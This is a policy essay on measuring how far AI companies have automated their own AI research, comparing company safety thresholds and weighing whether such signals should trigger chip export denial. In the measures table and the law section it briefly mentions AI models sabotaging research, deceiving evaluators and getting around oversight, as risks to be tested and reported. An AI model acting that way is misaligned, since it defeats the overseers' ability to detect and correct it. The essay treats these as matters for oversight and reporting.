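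On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a four-page warning, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

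De Zoete and Burnikell thought automated research might speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but they did not claim to know when or by how much. According to Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. They acknowledged that much of the statistical evidence came from the companies' internal estimates.

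Those estimates included Anthropic's index of research automation, the workload of OpenAI's agents, and the cost of running those agents compared with researchers' pay. The workload given in the letter was almost six eight-hour days for each researcher's day, whereas OpenAI had published a figure of 3.1 for mid-August. The workload may have risen sharply in the autumn, or the two figures may cover different groups of people. The institute's own tests could confirm that models were good at certain research tasks, but not how much of their work OpenAI's researchers had handed over.

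De Zoete and Burnikell also noted that governments risk learning about new capabilities late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. AISI adds in its primer that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do. If so, governments would have less reliable information when they most needed it.

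Burnham published the letter on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His main response was a call for international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a proposed "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, with four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
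- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and questioned Amodei and Hassabis about what they were seeing in their research. He asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models, but did not propose a law requiring them to disclose how automated their research was. AISI planned to draft voluntary standards, including one on transparency about automated research.

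The British case is weak support for using such evidence to trigger denial. Britain controls much less of the AI supply chain than the United States does, so it had less to withhold. It also chose talks and voluntary standards, which would do little harm if the warning proved wrong, so it could reasonably rely on company estimates it could not check. Cutting off another country's chips on the same evidence would be much riskier.

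### Fourteen measures that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 measures and rates how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. It identifies four as promising for confidential reports to governments.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Suggested for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tests | High | Low | |
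| 2. Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate | |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception | High | Low to moderate | |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low | |
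| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, and when people find them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | |
| 10. Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |
| 11. Number of researchers, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | |
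| 12. Division of computing power among activities | Moderate to high | High | Yes |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Yes |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | |

Test scores and staff surveys are the least sensitive measures, which is partly why companies already publish them. A government would learn more from data on AI's role in major decisions and on how companies use their chips, but either could reveal a company's strategy to its competitors. Confidential reporting is meant to prevent that.

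For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, staff would record what AI contributed, including whether it supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Companies could add these questions to their existing forms for approving training runs. The answers would cover the highest-level research work, where Toner and colleagues expect data to be scarce. But they would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

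How a company divides its computing power is a more objective measure. Suppose a company uses 10 per cent of its computing power to run agents for its own staff and 40 per cent to serve customers. If the company doubles in size, both shares stay the same. If the internal share rises to 30 per cent while the customer share stays at 40, AI is probably doing more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much more research gets done when models improve. These figures would at least show how much computing power companies put into research. However, if a new model did the same work with half the computing power, the internal share would fall even though research was just as automated.

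Computing's share of research spending is the easiest of the four to calculate but harder to interpret. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on staff and other costs, the share is 60 per cent. If it doubles its computing budget to pay for a bigger training run, the share rises to 75 per cent without any extra automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the share together with the division of computing power, which would show whether the money went on training or on running agents.

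Subversion incidents are more relevant to safety than to a lead. They might show that agents were doing important work badly, but a company could automate most of its research and have very few incidents.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive industry-wide totals to protect each company's secrets. These totals would show the general trend but could hide one company pulling ahead. If four companies of equal size each used 10 per cent of their computing power for internal agents, and one of them raised its share to 50 per cent, the industry's share would rise only to 20 per cent.

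Permission lists might be useful for a trigger because they record decisions and their dates, although Chan and colleagues do not suggest them to governments. If a company started letting AI launch large training runs without human approval, an inspector could find the rule that changed. Practice might still differ from the list, because managers can grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

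Most of the measures record automation that has already happened, so they would give a government little warning. They could also change very little just before a large acceleration because, by Amdahl's law, the overall speedup rises most when AI takes over the last few per cent of the work.

OpenAI has since suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. A base model has finished its initial training on text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Its perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. This measure doesn't depend on a changing set of benchmark questions, but it misses gains from later training, which produced much of the improvement in reasoning models.

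OpenAI has also agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. With enough access, they could see unreleased models and check how staff fill in their forms. A government would learn what they found only if the evaluators were free to report it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, every three months by default. A company could meet these requirements without disclosing what share of its research is done by AI or whether that share is rising.

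New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports are a poor way to track research automation, because a company could hand most of its research to AI agents without having an incident to report.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information about the computing power they use for training. Many frontier companies had stopped publishing such figures in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, and the Act largely exempts earlier research and testing. A model that an American company kept for its own researchers could fall outside the Act even if it sped up AI research more than any model on sale.

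The US Congress might go further. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act. According to Transformer, the bill would let the government suspend development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. To use that power well, officials would need to know what companies were building.

After the November elections, Wiblin saw signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protections at AI companies might attract supermajorities. The measures might need that much support, because President Trump opposes binding AI rules and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Companies could still report misleading figures under reporting rules, but whistleblower protections could help because employees are well placed to know when this happens.

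### Chips, electricity and hiring

A government can estimate the size of a company's computing operations without its cooperation. Satellites can photograph data centres, and their electricity supply limits how many chips they can run. If a site draws 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run about 200,000 chips. But nobody can tell from the electricity supply whether those chips are answering customers' questions, training a model or running AI research agents, and a company could triple its use of research agents without any visible change to the building.

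Chip counts are better for ruling out large-scale automation than for detecting it. A company with very few chips cannot run a huge automated workforce, however good its models are, but one with many chips might be using them to serve customers instead.

Hiring is visible too, because researchers list their jobs on sites such as LinkedIn. Changes in research staff are hard to interpret as evidence of automation, though. Chan and colleagues expect people's labour to become more valuable before full automation arrives, because AI makes each person more productive. A company close to automating its research might therefore be hiring faster than ever rather than cutting staff. Funding and changes of strategy also affect staff numbers.

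Evidence about Chinese companies is patchy, and it is better on chips than on automation. In July 2026, Transformer reported on leaked remarks that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had made to investors. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, and Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. He had less reason to tailor the figures to influence export controls than if he had been addressing Washington, although he might have wanted to lower investors' expectations.

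Transformer also reported that OpenAI planned to run its research intern on around eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. If so, DeepSeek could not match that computing power even if it stopped serving customers and training models. But a government could not tell from this comparison how DeepSeek's researchers use the chips they have. They might delegate as large a share of their work as OpenAI's researchers do, with far fewer agents and experiments.

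Even the chip figures are uncertain, because a Chinese company's chips may not be in China or in any official record. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. A count of legal chip sales to China would miss both. It was also unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. A government that sees a rival release a much better model may be unable to tell whether automated research, copying or human skill produced it.

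Chinese companies are easier to study than American ones in one respect. According to 80,000 Hours, most of them publish the weights of their best models, so American testers can run research tasks on those models for as long as they like. The tests would measure what the models can do, but not how the companies use them. They also wouldn't cover any stronger model that a company had kept for itself.

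### Whether deterrence can work with this evidence

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that the deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* has an observability problem. A state that threatens to disable a rival's project before the rival can run AI research without people has to know how close the rival is to that point. The visible signs, such as chips and data centres, are indirect, and the decisive change could happen in software. The state might fail to notice that a rival was about to reach that point, or attack a project that was far from reaching it.

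A defender of deterrence can reply that the state doesn't need a precise measurement. A very large project needs many chips and many people, some of whom will talk, and a state with good spies can combine several weak signals. The leader might also be more cautious because it would not know how much automation its rival would tolerate before attacking.

This reply works only if rivals can also see restraint. If a company slows its research but its data centres look as busy as before, a rival may attack anyway, and the company gains no safety by slowing down. The reply is more convincing for limited sabotage, where a mistake might be survivable, than for missile strikes. Part of the solution may be verification technologies, which would let states that distrust each other check whether both are keeping an agreement. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on them. Until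 they exist, each side would have to infer what the other's chips are doing.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Companies have reasons to overstate their automation as well as to understate it. Strong results attract customers and recruits, and Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish those and leave out weak ones. Selling shares gives companies another reason to overstate. Investors can sue over false statements in listing documents, which discourages outright invention. But vague claims, such as Anthropic's about undefined "contributions" to its code, are hard to prove false.

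A company that fears government intervention has a reason to understate automation. It might classify AI's work as ordinary software, or have a person approve each step without reading it. Neither would necessarily break a reporting rule.

The policy attached to a trigger would change companies' motives for reporting high or low automation figures. If high figures led the US government to cut off chip sales to Chinese companies, American AI companies would gain from reporting high figures, because the cutoff would hurt their competitors. A company that sold chips to China would want everyone's figures to be low. If high figures instead led to limits on American research, American AI companies would gain from reporting low ones.

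Governments can make misreporting harder by choosing measures that they can check against existing records. Companies already record research spending for tax purposes, so a government could compare a reported computing share with a tax return. Staff surveys lack such records, although Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to run them with standard questions. A government could also require a company to use the same definitions in its share documents and its confidential reports, which would make it harder to give investors a high figure and regulators a low one.

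## Written thresholds and how a denial trigger would perform

Several AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for automated research. A company that crosses one must strengthen its own safeguards or explain why the risk is acceptable. The companies do not ask governments in these policies to withhold anything from a rival, so a state that borrowed a company's threshold for denial would be using it for a purpose the company did not intend.

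### What the companies have written

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can do AI research without people, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

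*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was coming. OpenAI was still applying the old one on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. That designation was for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any model has reached High or Critical for self-improvement, though High may be close. In August its research organisation had about three agent-workdays of help for each day of human work, but people often had to step in, and the framework has no rule for how many unreliable assistants equal one good engineer.

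OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

Anthropic has changed its threshold several times. In March 2025 it set one level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up progress. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company replaced the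 whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It has no separate threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic will consider the current threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is going twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best extended run before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

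A doubled pace means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, their combined effect is ninefold, so a year at the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers had found the February wording ambiguous. In March, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI quadrupled their output. If productivity counted, that would have been evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

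Anthropic recommends that a company past this threshold make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the company's models. This is the part of the policy closest to denial, since it aims to keep models away from foreign governments. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard without regard to what its competitors do. Its own plan is to do security research, keep detailed logs of AI development, run alignment tests and get outside review.

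Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed Anthropic's November decision not to declare the threshold crossed. The policy's wording gives his objection some support, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace falls just short of an observed doubling. Deciding whether to expect one requires a forecast, and honest people could easily disagree.

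Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Both levels call for tighter security. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes the company's reason, that someone might misuse such models to obtain or spread other powerful AI. Google DeepMind does not appear to have declared either level crossed.

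| Company | Speed of AI progress that counts | Degree of automation that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | An agent better than human research scientists |
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Replacing any AI research team at comparable cost |

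Suppose automation tripled the pace of AI progress for six months. That would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the pace OpenAI sets for Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means in its own threshold.

### Proposals from outside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a good deal of data on how much AI contributes to their research, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) notes that neither has proposed values at which those metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's doubling threshold applies to the pace of progress, and nobody at the company has said what should happen when Claude leads 40 or 60 per cent of the work.

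The paper proposes testing people instead. Independent auditors would pick an experiment or a change to a training method and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, any work that depended on that experiment or change would stop until they could, and a team that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything. This would be a useful check on oversight but a poor measure of a national lead, because a team might understand its work perfectly and still be working five times as fast as before.

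The paper also cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. This warning applies to code share, which is easy to count.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit with an $875,000 grant to work on the subject, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, a much milder step than denial. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which opens the institute's series on thresholds, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

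Fist and colleagues want the government to specify thresholds, but they oppose legally requiring companies to disclose how automated their research is. They would prefer that companies publish this information voluntarily, and would mandate public disclosure only for matters of risk management. A government that followed both recommendations could have a threshold but no guaranteed supply of data to compare with it.

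They also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that comes fairly close to a legal automation trigger. It would require only a report on an internal model that had, without prompting, shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The word "materially" leaves open how much acceleration would count. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, though Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January.

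Amodei has proposed a rule that would not require measuring automation. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones. A six-month development cycle would stretch to eight or nine months if nothing useful happened during the wait. In practice, the company would keep working with its previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

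Amodei would also let the authorities block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits and it lacked matching safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would also need a threshold, since somebody must decide which systems are too powerful.

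OpenAI suggested a different yardstick in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. Both problems would complicate a domestic safety rule, and they are more serious for a policy that depends on comparing an American company with a Chinese one.

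No government appears to have adopted an automation trigger for denial, but the US government has already denied access without one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the national security concerns behind the order as undefined. The order covered citizens of allied countries as well as rivals, a much broader denial than most strategists recommend.

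### Four triggers on the same date

Suppose the US government had adopted one of four triggers and checked it at the end of September 2026. The table uses only information that was public by then.

| Trigger | Evidence | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code (May); 75% of Google's new code (April) | Yes |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | 26% at Anthropic (August) | Yes, by one point |
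| Measured uplift of two | No published trial of AI researchers; a main estimate of 1.46 at one software company | No |
| Sustained doubling of AI progress | Anthropic found no sustained doubling caused by AI | No |

The code trigger would have fired at Google about a year earlier, since AI was writing half of the company's new code by the autumn of 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since then, so a government that had acted on code share would have started denial without any visible change in the pace of AI progress.

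The research trigger fires, but by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in how Anthropic's models rated the work. It would not have fired at a threshold of 30 per cent.

Whether uplift meets the threshold depends on what counts as "measured". The table counts only controlled comparisons. If the government also accepted staff estimates, the fourfold median in Anthropic's March poll would be twice the threshold. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, inferred from code output, would also be enough.

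Whether the doubling trigger would have fired depends on how the government treats uncertainty. METR's interval, 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, became public only later in the autumn. A government that required the whole interval to lie above 2 would still have waited, while one that required only a reasonable chance of a doubling would have acted.

Combining the triggers doesn't remove the choice. A rule requiring any one of them would have fired in 2025, and a rule requiring all four would not have fired. A rule requiring two would have fired in September, when Anthropic published its index, but both signals would have been about how much work staff give to AI, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than two.

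All of this evidence comes from American companies. There is usually too little data on DeepSeek or Alibaba to tell whether they have met the same triggers.

### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

The quick check for a doubled pace would have raised more false alarms than real ones, and a trigger for self-sustaining acceleration could have the same problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration. A trigger fires in 80 per cent of cases where it has, and in 30 per cent of cases where it hasn't. In 100 such situations:

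- 10 are real, and the trigger fires in 8 of them.
- 90 are not, and the trigger fires in 27 of them.

The trigger fires in 35 of 100 cases, and 8 of those are real, so an alarm raises the probability of a real case from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. When the trigger does not fire, the probability falls to about 3 per cent, because only 2 of the remaining 65 cases are real.

These rates are invented. Nobody can estimate the real ones, since nobody has yet observed self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. But we can see which of them matter most:

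| Probability before the alarm | After it, with 30% false alarms | After it, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 30% | 53% | 87% |
| 50% | 73% | 94% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching every real case. Even with a perfect hit rate, an alarm with a 30 per cent false alarm rate would raise a 10 per cent probability of acceleration only to 27 per cent. The table also suggests why advisers may still disagree after seeing the same alarm. An adviser who started at 50 per cent would now think acceleration likely, while one who started at 10 per cent would still think it unlikely.

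If the alarms' errors were independent, a second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability from 23 to 44 per cent, and a third would raise it to 68 per cent. But the errors will often be correlated. For example, a new model that writes very long code could raise code share, output per engineer and agents' running time at once, with little effect on research.

The case for denial also depends on whether self-sustaining acceleration would make the leader's advantage reinforce itself. If there were a 50 per cent chance of that, the probability of the condition denial is supposed to address would be about 11 per cent rather than 23 per cent.

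### Why a reliable signal may come too late

Chip controls stop a rival from buying more chips but leave it with the ones it already has. Suppose a rival owns 100,000 advanced chips and adds 100,000 a year, 60,000 of them imported, and the leading state then blocks all the imports. The last column uses the same assumption as the earlier growth example (λ = 0.5), under which having a quarter of the chips halves the pace of research.

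| Months after imports stop | Chips without controls | Chips with controls | Rival's research pace, compared with no controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 6 | 150,000 | 120,000 | 89% |
| 12 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 84% |
| 24 | 300,000 | 180,000 | 77% |

After six months of denial, the rival's research is only 11 per cent slower than it would have been. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would take about six to eight months to become noticeable in the public index, and a government might need another three to write the rules and bring them into force. So 15 to 17 months would pass from the start of the acceleration before denial had slowed the rival's research by even 11 per cent. In that time, at the doubled pace, AI would have made as much progress as it used to make in about two and a half years or more.

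The rival could also stockpile chips. If it bought a year's worth of imports before the controls began, it would own 160,000 chips on the first day and 200,000 a year later, as many as without controls. A published trigger would make this easier, because the rival could also read Anthropic's reports and see the threshold approaching. The rival would have a strong reason to try, though limited supply might prevent such a large purchase.

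Other kinds of denial work at different speeds. Blocking remote access to foreign data centres takes away computing power that the rival is already using, and could work within days. Closing accounts that a rival uses for distillation could work as quickly, at least until it opened new ones. The June order to Anthropic was one of these fast measures. Controls on chipmaking equipment are slower than controls on chips, since they affect what a rival's factories can produce years later. No control can recall a model whose weights are already on the rival's computers.

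A late but reliable signal could therefore still be useful for deciding when to cut off cloud services and access to models. For chips, and even more for chipmaking equipment, a government would have to decide before such a signal was likely to exist.

### The case for an early, noisy trigger

The main argument for acting early is that wrongly blocking chip sales is easier to correct than wrongly allowing them. A government that blocks sales over a false alarm can resume them later, but it cannot get back chips it has already sold. The growth models also support acting before the rival's own feedback loop becomes self-sustaining.

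In the earlier example, the trigger gives 27 false alarms for every 8 real ones, so acting on it is worthwhile if the benefit of denial in a real case is more than about 3.4 times the harm in a false one. Someone who believes that a lasting lead in AI would decide the balance of power will think the true ratio is far higher.

But the benefit of denial is only what it would save, which is less than the full value of the lead. If denial preserved the lead in only a third of the real cases, the benefit of a success would have to be about ten times the harm of a false alarm. A third might be too high for a target country that already holds a large stock of chips, makes some of its own and copies foreign models.

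### The case against it

Mistaken denial is also hard to reverse. Once Chinese companies have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not switch back when sales resume, which would leave the United States with less to withhold the next time. A false alarm could damage talks on joint limits, and after two or three, officials might reasonably start ignoring the trigger.

Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences, and the same approach would suit a government. A noisy signal could justify compulsory reporting, better protection against theft, and drafting export rules in advance, which would shorten the delay above by three months. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false, but the rival could keep buying chips in the meantime.

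Many supporters of early denial don't need a trigger. Amodei wants the chip controls tightened now and urged Congress to pass three bills to do so, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A trigger is worth having only if the government would act differently when it has not been met. In the example, the government would have to be willing to sell advanced chips to China once the estimated chance of self-sustaining acceleration had fallen to 3 per cent. An official who would still refuse the sale, perhaps because of China's military, has reasons for denial that don't depend on measurements of AI research.
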